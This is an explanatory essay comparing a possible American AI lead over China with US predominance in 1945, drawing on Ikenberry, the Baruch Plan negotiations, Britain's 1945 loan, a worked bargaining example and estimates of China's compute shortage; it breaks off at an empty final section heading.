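# How an AI lead would differ from American predominance in 1945

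## What is being compared, and when does a difference matter?

In 1945 the United States was far stronger than any other country. It made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and held most of the gold that governments kept as reserves. It had the largest navy and air force, and it alone had atomic bombs. Germany and Japan lay in ruins, and the war had badly damaged or impoverished Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Predominance here means that one state far exceeds every other in wealth, production, finance and arms together.

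American governments used that strength to build institutions. Between 1944 and 1951 they led the founding of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. Much of this order outlived the Cold War.

Some people hope that a country leading in artificial intelligence could do something similar. An AI lead is the distance between the most advanced AI of one country or coalition and that of its nearest rival. Analysts measure it either in months or by what the leader's systems can do that the rival's cannot. A three-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Most of the discussion assumes that the United States leads, alone or with allies, and that China is the nearest rival. It also tends to concern AI at or beyond the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most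 or all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

### The hope of turning a lead into a settlement

A settlement is a lasting agreement among major powers on rules, institutions and shares of power. A state needs leverage to get one on good terms. Leverage is the ability to change what others agree to through what the state can offer, withhold or threaten. It depends heavily on the other side's fallback, which is what that side can expect if the talks fail. A government that would do fairly well without an agreement has no reason to concede much for one.

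In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hopes that the United States and its democratic allies will build a healthy lead, say two years, and use part of it to make their own systems safe. Once they were clearly going to win, they would "offer a deal to China and other adversaries". The adversaries would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of noninterference in their affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know they have lost, and he wants the offer made partly to head off a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects. Under the plan's own assumptions, it would fail with a lead of only two months, because neither side would dare to slow down.

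The plan rests on a very high estimate of how much a lead is worth. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, when a hundred-hour ground war left 292 dead on the coalition side and at least 20,000 on the Iraqi side. He thinks a lead of a couple of years might even be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

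The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superiority on that scale a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough to let its holder dominate every other power. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, points out that domination may take much more than the power to destroy. It is not obvious that the United States had such an advantage in 1945. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader suggested that quick atomic attacks on Soviet cities could have let the United States dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

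A state with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate terms without anyone's consent. The comparison with 1945 is therefore most useful for leads that fall short of that, or for a leader that could dictate terms but would rather not.

Other analysts put a lower value on a lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this would not work. The report names five routes by which AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political after-effects. Loss of control could leave the leader weaker. At the research organisation RAND, Frelinger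 and Mueller argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that belief in an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race.

### Ikenberry's account of 1945

Even if an AI lead did bring great power, whoever held that power would still have to turn it into an order that others accept. The best-known explanation of how the United States did this is *After Victory* (2000), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry. Ikenberry asks why a country at its strongest would agree to limits on what it could do, and why weaker countries would tie themselves to a much stronger one that might abuse them.

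In Ikenberry's account, when a great war ends, the old rules have collapsed and the winner holds a "windfall" of power. It can use its strength to win every dispute over who gets what, abandon the other states and go home, or try to turn its position into an order that they will support.

A victor's lead over other states is largest just after the war, and it shrinks as defeated and exhausted states recover. A government that expects this has a reason to build an order, giving up some gains now in exchange for rules that will still suit it when it is weaker. It can do this through institutions, which are hard to dismantle once states have organised their affairs around them.

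Weaker states also expect the leader to decline, so they might do better to refuse an agreement now and bargain once it has weakened. They also fear that the leader will dominate or desert them in the meantime. To make an early agreement worth having, the leader has to offer an institutional bargain, in which it accepts limits on its own power and the weaker states accept its leadership and rules in return.

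Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. Under a constitution, a party that wins an election gains no right to crush the losers for good, so the losers can safely accept defeat. Institutions between states can have some of the same effect if they "limit the returns to power".

How far such a bargain can go depends on the size of the gap in power and the kind of government involved. A very strong state has more to trade, and its neighbours have more to fear from having no agreement. Ikenberry thinks democracies make more believable promises, partly because outsiders can watch their decisions and argue for changes.

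Ikenberry tests the idea on three settlements. Britain was the leading power after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, but most of the other powers were autocracies, and a proposed general security guarantee failed because the states could not make binding commitments. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919, and blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed chances. In 1945 the leading state's power advantage was greater than in 1815 or 1919, and its main partners were democracies or, like West Germany and Japan, became democracies under occupation.

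Ikenberry's theory rests on three cases, which cannot prove much, and its explanation of 1919 relies on one man's character, which makes the theory harder to disprove. The order he explains also held only among the industrial democracies, while the Soviet Union, the strongest rival, stayed outside it. Aschenbrenner's deal would have to include the strongest rival, which is not a democracy, and Ikenberry's theory implies that this is harder to achieve.

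### The realist reply

Realists, international relations scholars who explain events mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that institutions kept the peace among the great powers. In *The Myth of the Liberal Order*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2018, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the long peace was a by-product of the dangerous balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, and then of a brief period of American dominance. Answering critics on the History News Network, Allison pointed out that more than 40 of the 70 peaceful years fell within the Cold War.

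That figure is weaker evidence against Ikenberry than it may seem, because Allison is explaining why the great powers did not fight each other, while Ikenberry is explaining why America's allies stayed with it. The Soviet threat could still account for the allies' loyalty, though, and Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to measure. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller praised Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubted that institutions such as NATO effectively limit what the strongest state can do. If they do not, the leader's offer to accept limits on its power was worth little.

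Ikenberry's best evidence comes from the years after the Soviet collapse. Many realists expected the Western alliances to weaken once the common enemy had gone, but the alliances held. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) credits this to American restraint and the binding effect of institutions. Some realists argue instead that America was by then too strong for anyone to balance against. The 1990s are consistent with both explanations. Later events have tested Ikenberry's theory harder, and *Reflections on After Victory* (Ikenberry 2019) revisits it in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and the Trump administration's attack on the order.

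The dispute matters for AI because each explanation implies different requirements for an AI leader. If fear of the Soviet Union held the order together, the leader needs a common enemy, or some danger that frightens its partners as much. If American strength held it together, the lead has to be large and lasting. If Ikenberry is right, the leader also needs a way to bind itself that others will believe. All three probably contributed after 1945, but nobody can reliably say in what proportion.

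### A test for differences

People who write about AI often draw on the 1940s. Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States and its allies needed decades and two world wars to create the UN, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank). He warns that AI may not allow that much time. An OpenAI paper suggests that the early Cold War is perhaps the closest historical analogue to AI. Aschenbrenner uses nuclear nonproliferation as his precedent, in which America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and other countries accepted a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power.

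Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and its central finding is that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ. Critics of the comparison are right that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that software is harder to detect than fissile material, that private companies do much of the work on AI, and that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. But researchers still take from nuclear history a vocabulary for strategic problems, a sense of which bold proposals governments have seriously considered, and warnings about what will not work. The warnings often come from the differences. For example, a policy that succeeded with uranium because inspectors could weigh it would likely fail with software.

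Hatz's review also gives a reason to be cautious about Aschenbrenner's precedent. It reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, the end of America's nuclear lead did more to make the treaty possible than the lead itself did.

Most of the works in the review compare two technologies and the ways of governing them. Comparing an AI lead with American predominance means comparing two whole positions of power, and few scholars have attempted exactly that. It is hard to know which of the many differences matter. Because the question is about causes, a workable test is that a difference matters only if the missing feature helped produce the result in 1945 and nothing in the AI case replaces it. Neither Ikenberry nor Hatz states the test in this form.

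American strength in the 1940s rested on steel, oil and shipyards, while an AI lead would rest on chips, electricity and data centres. This difference is trivial, because other governments joined the postwar order to get goods, dollars and protection. An AI leader would attract similar support if it had things they wanted as badly.

The condition of the other powers is a serious difference. Ikenberry holds that the sharp inequality of power in 1945 made European governments particularly eager for agreements that would commit and restrain the United States, so this feature passes the first half of the test. China would enter negotiations over AI with working factories, a large army and nuclear weapons. If the AI lead kept growing, a rival's prospects without a deal might still become as poor as those of a bombed-out country, which is what Aschenbrenner assumes. If AGI turns into power slowly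 and unevenly, as CNAS thinks it might, nothing would replace the ruin of 1945 as a reason to seek a deal.

An AI leader is commonly said to lack four features of America's position in 1945. The first is ruined rivals. The second is a wartime alliance whose members had planned the peace while they were still fighting. The third is an advantage that was both broad and visible. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, but a country might reach superintelligence without its rivals, or even its own government, being sure of it. The fourth is time. The main postwar institutions took from 1944 to 1951 to build, even on Ikenberry's dating, which leaves out the failed attempt of 1919.

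## What did American predominance achieve, and where did it fail?

American strength had very different effects on different countries after 1945. Allies joined an American-led order, and the defeated enemies came under military occupation. The Soviet Union, an ally until the war ended, gave up very little that it cared about. An AI leader facing China would be in a position closest to that of the United States facing the Soviet Union, because China would be neither a dependent ally nor an occupied country.

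### Allies and occupied enemies

*The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (Ikenberry, 1993) notes that Britain and the United States did most of the negotiating over the postwar monetary system. Fear of the Soviet Union later helped hold the allies together. NATO was America's first peacetime military alliance, and a chronology from the Ford Library Museum records that the Western Europeans themselves asked for it in response to the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

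Occupation gave the United States a more direct kind of control. General Douglas MacArthur ran Japan almost alone, and the American government refused Soviet requests for a four-power council to supervise him. It could refuse because American troops held the country. Similarly, the Soviet Union could ignore American complaints about Romania and Bulgaria because the Red Army was there. An AI lead would not by itself put the leading country's troops in a rival's capital, so the rebuilding of Germany and Japan is poor evidence of what such a lead could achieve.

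### London, September 1945

The bomb's first test in diplomacy came five weeks after Hiroshima, when the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met in London from 11 September to 2 October 1945. According to the State Department, they discussed peace treaties with Italy, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Finland. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet side easier to deal with. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that at a reception he told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling went on.

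Byrnes wanted more democratic governments in Romania and Bulgaria before he would discuss treaties with them. Stalin directed Molotov by cable, often more than once a day. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, quotes these cables at length and concludes that Stalin saw extra toughness as the best way to devalue the American bomb. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania. The next day he reasoned that if the talks failed, the Western powers might sign a treaty with Italy without Moscow, and Moscow could then sign its own treaties with Germany's former allies in Eastern Europe. He was content with that alternative, and the bomb did not make it any worse for him.

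Byrnes also offered a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Molotov liked the idea, but Stalin suspected it was meant to give the United States an equal say in Europe and to weaken Soviet alliances there. On Stalin's orders, Molotov then demanded that France and China leave the discussion of most of the treaties, and the meeting stalled over this procedural point. Harry Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, appealed to Stalin directly, without success. On 27 September Stalin told Molotov to show "complete adamancy", adding that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. The conference ended without even a joint communiqué.

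The Soviet side gained nothing either. It had asked for a share in running Japan and for a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in western Libya, and the Western ministers refused both. Molotov was ready to settle if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, so a trade may have been possible. Byrnes later described the meeting as a test of strength that taught the Soviet leaders they could not force the Americans to accept their position. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Byrnes, previously a hawk on the bomb, came to support international control of atomic energy once he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. He took a proposal to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

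### The refusal to join Bretton Woods

America's economic strength was much greater than its atomic strength, but it did not win Soviet cooperation either. Soviet delegates bargained hard at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944. Pechatnov (2017), in *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference*, finds that Soviet experts understood the plans for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank well and consistently favoured joining both. The Kremlin overruled them because of what Pechatnov calls its Cold War calculations. Moscow never officially explained the decision, so accounts of its motives are partly guesswork, but the change of mind seems to have begun in the autumn of 1945, around the time of the London meeting.

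Withholding help did not work well either. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman may have hardened Soviet attitudes by cancelling lend-lease, the wartime supply programme.

The Soviet Union stayed out, even though it had suffered enormous damage in the war and its own specialists thought membership would benefit the country. Plans such as Aschenbrenner's, which rely on offering the rival a share of the benefits of advanced AI, could fail in the same way. A rival may turn down a real benefit if accepting it means depending on institutions that the leader dominates.

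### Three plans for the atom

The plans for international control of atomic energy are the closest parallel in the 1940s to the deal Aschenbrenner proposes. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to give it up eventually and to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy if every other country accepted strict controls.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that produced the first detailed version in March 1946. Its consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the drafting. They thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and other raw materials for atomic energy and run every dangerous plant. National governments could still do research and operate power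 stations, with fuel "denatured" to make it hard to use in a weapon. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that denaturing was impractical.

The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the system broke down. The consultants estimated that a government seizing a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, giving other countries time to go to war. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, records that Lilienthal accepted that the plan was only a warning device and argued that absolute security was unattainable.

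Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal, wanted more than a warning. The version he put to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. It kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons and requiring countries to destroy existing bombs within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. A committee would then work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians believe Moscow did not expect Washington to accept this and put it forward largely as propaganda.

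### Inspection first or disarmament first

The two sides disagreed most deeply about the order of controls and disarmament. The American plan put controls first, beginning with a survey of raw materials in every country, including the Soviet Union. Disarmament came last. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out that Baruch did promise that the United States would eliminate its whole stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. But the Americans never said when that would be, or when they would stop making new bombs. In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech, they tested atomic weapons at Bikini. Gromyko wanted disarmament first and the details of control later.

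Each sequence of steps left one side exposed partway through. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and atomic facilities, giving the Americans a list of targets, while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same point at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Wallace later lost his job for publicly criticizing American policy.

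Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to know whether anyone else was making them. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading scientific adviser, pointed out that America had sent most of its army home while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

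There may have been no sequence that both sides could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough for the Americans that Stalin would not have seen as a threat to his state's survival. Stalin did make a small concession in November 1946, when he approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared plants and had almost nothing to offer on hidden plants, which the Americans were worried about.

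The quarrel over the veto took up a lot of time but mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules said. The United States had insisted on a veto when the UN Charter was drafted, because it would not let others order its troops into action. By attacking the veto, Baruch gave Moscow an easy reason to oppose his plan without arguing about inspection. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the control body might make some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not follow this up.

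### Why Moscow saw a permanent American advantage

Stalin had good reason to think that the American advantage would remain after the United States gave up its bombs. Acheson's consultants had assured their own government that the early disclosures would contain almost no practical know-how, and that much of America's superiority lay in its experience of running the plants. After disarmament, American engineers would still know how to build a bomb, while the treaty would forbid Soviet engineers to learn by trying. In return, the Soviet Union would get some protection against a surprise atomic attack, and access to peaceful uses of atomic energy, which were much further off than people then believed.

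The proposed Authority did not reassure Moscow, because the United States and its friends had a large majority in the United Nations. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in practice. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's technological lead.

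The Commission approved a report based on the American plan at the end of December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan. The talks continued until November 1949.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By the middle of 1946 the Americans had also lost hope and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The episode therefore cannot show how a rival would respond to a generous and sincere offer from a leader, but it does show how a lead can make such an offer less likely. Wu suggests that American officials, who thought the Soviet Union was further from a bomb than it was, believed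 they could get international control on their own terms and could safely insist on certain points.

### Why the atomic monopoly bought so little

For most of the period the United States had very few bombs. Two series of figures are in common use.

| Year | Official US count | Natural Resources Defense Council |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
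| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series differ mostly in their dates. Each figure in the second falls about halfway between two successive official ones, as it would if the official series counted bombs at mid-year and the second at year-end. Six months make a large difference when a stockpile triples or quadruples in a year. Sources are not always careful about the date of the count. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, give the figure of 13 for the end of 1947. Totals also depend on what counts as a bomb, because the weapons were stored as parts that crews had to assemble. Secrecy was so tight that in January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the real number was about seven.

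Getting the bombs to their targets would have been hard. At the end of the war only the B-29 could carry them, and it was a propeller bomber at a time when air forces were turning to jet fighters. Soviet radar and anti-aircraft defences were also improving. American planners had trouble even choosing targets, because they knew so little about where things were in the Soviet Union, whose atomic facilities were widely scattered.

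The Soviet Union could also have answered an atomic attack by invading Western Europe, and this threat to its allies gave the United States a reason for restraint. The Red Army shrank from about 500 divisions at the end of the war to 175, but the remaining divisions were better armed and more mobile. The Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. In a war, Soviet forces would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

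Spies helped Moscow catch up sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British team on the American bomb project, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet official in Canada, defected and revealed spy networks in Canada and the United States, as well as a British atomic spy, Alan Nunn May, according to the UK Government's *What's the context* (2020). The Americans also helped openly by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had built the bomb, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. A government that expects to have its own bomb in a few years has less reason to make concessions to get another country to give up its bombs.

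Finally, the Americans did not want to use the bomb again. According to CrimeReads, Truman privately seemed to regret the atomic bombings of Japan, and kept saying that he had ordered the use of the weapons once and never wanted to do it again. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home.

Some of these reasons would not apply to AI. Bombs were scarce because uranium and plutonium were hard to make, while a country with enough computing power can quickly copy a finished AI system. But the leader could again face espionage and a rival able to hurt its allies, and it might again not want to attack.

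### The case for preventive war

Several American generals, among them Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb and ending the American monopoly. So did the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was certain and that it was better to fight early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, often remembered as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

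Truman's government did none of this. The public was weary, and many officials believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war. They also thought the monopoly would last for years, so they saw no need to hurry. By rough estimates, a general war would have killed millions of people in the Soviet Union and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies. Open talk of preventive war grew in Washington only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

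### Did the monopoly achieve more than it seems?

Some people credit the nuclear monopoly with keeping the Red Army out of Western Europe, where the forces facing it were weak. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack even though it failed to make the Soviets give up what they already had, which is harder to do. The timing of the Korean War fits this view. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South only in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, though the communist victory in China in 1949 had also changed his calculations.

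It is hard to show that the bomb deterred Stalin from an attack he wanted to make. The American military generally believed in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union wished to avoid a fight, and the country had other reasons for caution, having just lost more than twenty million people. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from taking risks. While it lasted, communist governments consolidated their hold on Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. The monopoly may have limited how far he would go, but the evidence supports no stronger claim.

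The claim that Washington could have pressed harder is also stronger than it first appears. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a preventive strike could have become a realistic option if American officials had been more alarmed by the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. An ultimatum might have worked on a more easily frightened government, but Stalin had decided in September 1945 to respond to atomic pressure by conceding less, so the Americans would probably have had to carry out the threat. They had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The Americans therefore had both a sizeable stockpile and a monopoly for little more than a year, and they did not know how short that period would be.

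## Would rivals be as weak as the other powers were in 1945?

The war left many governments with poor prospects unless they could come to terms with Washington. The United States used this weakness to win concessions, though some were worth little. Britain is the clearest example of both.

### Britain runs out of dollars

Britain won the war but was close to bankruptcy when it ended. It had sold many of its foreign investments and owed large sums to India, Egypt and other countries that had supplied its armies. Its exports had fallen to less than a third of their pre-war volume because its factories had switched to making arms. Britain could manage with so few exports only because the United States had been sending it food, oil and weapons under Lend-Lease since 1941, without asking for payment at the time.

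Congress had approved Lend-Lease as a wartime measure, and on 21 August 1945, a week after Japan surrendered, Truman announced that the program was over. British officials had expected the war against Japan to last many more months and had counted on using that time to rebuild Britain's exports. The atomic bomb helped end the war early and so brought forward the country's financial crisis.

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury, had described three possible outcomes earlier that year. "Justice" was a large American gift, so called because Britain had fought for longer than the United States. "Temptation" was a large loan on American terms. "Starvation Corner", Britain's fallback, meant doing without American help, with harsher rationing, tight state control of trade and a retreat from commitments abroad. The new Labour government had just won an election by promising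 houses and a health service, and it did not think it could ask voters to accept this fallback.

Keynes went to Washington in September hoping for about $5 billion, as a gift or at least free of interest. In December he came back with a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, plus $650 million to settle the Lend-Lease account. Britain would repay both over fifty years, starting in 1951.

As a condition of the loan, Britain had to join the Bretton Woods institutions and support American plans for freer trade, which threatened the low tariffs that countries of the British Empire charged each other. Britain also had to make sterling convertible within a year of the loan taking effect, so that foreigners who earned pounds in trade could exchange them for dollars. The Bretton Woods agreement would have given it about five years. The House of Commons approved the loan by 345 votes to 98, with most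 Conservatives abstaining.

Sterling became convertible on 15 July 1947. Foreign holders of pounds rushed to exchange them for dollars because they wanted American goods that Britain could not supply. After five weeks Britain suspended convertibility, having spent most of a loan it had expected to last for years. It did not restore convertibility until the end of 1958.

American negotiators got Britain to sign terms that few British politicians liked, but Britain was too weak to carry out the most important one. Washington then became more generous. The Marshall Plan, which began in 1948, gave Western Europe mostly grants, and the Americans put up with European restrictions on dollar imports for another decade. Most of the empire's trade preferences also survived the tariff talks of 1947. Britain's poverty had given the United States leverage in 1945, but by 1947 it was also a problem for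 the United States, which did not want its main ally to collapse.

### Soviet losses without Soviet concessions

The Soviet Union had suffered far more than Britain. About 27 million of its people had died, more than one in eight of the pre-war population. A Soviet state commission counted 1,710 towns, 70,000 villages and about 32,000 industrial enterprises wrecked, although its totals may be high because it was building a case against Germany. Steel output fell by a third between 1940 and 1945, to about a sixth of American output. A famine in 1946 and 1947 then killed at least a million people.

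Moscow wanted American money. Molotov asked for a $6 billion credit in January 1945, and in August his government applied for $1 billion. The State Department left the second request unanswered for months, later explaining that it had mislaid the papers. When it replied, it proposed to discuss the loan along with Eastern Europe and other disputes. The two governments never agreed on a loan. In July 1947 Molotov walked out of the Paris talks on the Marshall Plan, and Moscow made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay out as well.

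Britain and the Soviet Union responded differently because their governments had different fallbacks. Britain imported much of its food, had to pay for a lot of it in dollars, and had a government that voters could remove. The Soviet Union grew its own food, pumped its own oil, and was taking machinery and goods from eastern Germany and Germany's former allies. Stalin could also make his people put up with almost anything, and his government kept exporting grain during the famine. A government's fallback therefore depends on what the government can bear, which may be far worse than what its people would choose.

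### Illustration: how a better fallback changes a deal

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a leader and a rival have 100 units of benefit to share if they agree, and that each gets only its fallback if they don't. Suppose also that an agreement gives each side its fallback plus half of the gain, which is the 100 units minus both fallbacks. For a simple division like this one, this rule gives the same result as the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

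| Leader's fallback | Rival's fallback | Gain from agreement | Leader gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

A rival with a fallback of 10 is in a position like Britain's. If the leader's fallback is 50, the gain from an agreement is 40, each side gets half of it, and the split is 70 to 30. If the rival's fallback is 35, the gain is only 15 and the split is 57.5 to 42.5. The leader's fallback is still 50, but it gets 12.5 units less because the rival has a higher fallback.

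Because the gain from a deal is 15 units instead of 40, each side also loses less by walking out, so a quarrel over procedure like the one in London can more easily end the talks.

The leader could try to make up the difference by improving its own fallback, which would happen if its AI made it richer and safer even without an agreement. But if the rival can get 35 on its own, it will not accept an agreement that gives the leader more than 65, so once the leader's fallback reaches 65, neither side gains by agreeing. If the leader expects to get 75 on its own and the rival still expects 35, they will not agree, although at least one of them must be wrong.

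The rule simplifies real negotiations by assuming that both sides know the fallbacks, that they can divide the benefits in any proportion and that the agreement will hold.

### China's economy and armed forces

China looks much stronger today than Britain or even the Soviet Union did in 1945. The Soviet economy was then about a quarter the size of the American one. China's is a little under two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger after adjusting for China's lower prices. China makes well over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value, while the United States makes about a sixth, down from about half in 1945. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which matters for AI because data centres use a lot of it.

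China had about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025, compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Soviet Union had none in 1945. Even if China could deliver only a small part of its arsenal, it could destroy many American cities.

China has economic troubles, including a long property slump and an ageing population. But unlike Britain's government in 1945, China's is not desperate for foreign credit, and the country lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows.

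### China's shortage of compute

China's shortage of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the closest parallel to Britain's shortage of dollars. China needs compute to compete in advanced AI, and the United States controls much of the supply by limiting exports of chips and the machines that make them.

Estimates of the shortage use the Nvidia H100, an American chip, as their unit. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. The site, in Inner Mongolia, belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, and used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had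 the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The national totals are also lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. That estimate measures ownership and excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

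Smuggling has added substantially to China's computing power. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, compared with the roughly 0.17 gigawatts used by the computers at the Horinger site.

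China cannot yet make up the difference at home. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028. But the shortage depends partly on American policy. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading away export controls in deals with Beijing and enforcing them strictly, and expects policy to fall somewhere in between.

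The leverage this shortage gives the United States depends on what China wants from AI. Britain needed dollars to buy food, whereas China can feed its people and run its factories without the extra chips it needs to build the most advanced AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). If he is right, the shortage hurts them less than one would expect from the raw numbers. It would hurt them much more if the most advanced systems became essential to economic growth or defence. Britain's shortage was already painful when the talks began, while the worst effects of China's are still a forecast, which Beijing may not believe.

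### What an undamaged rival can do

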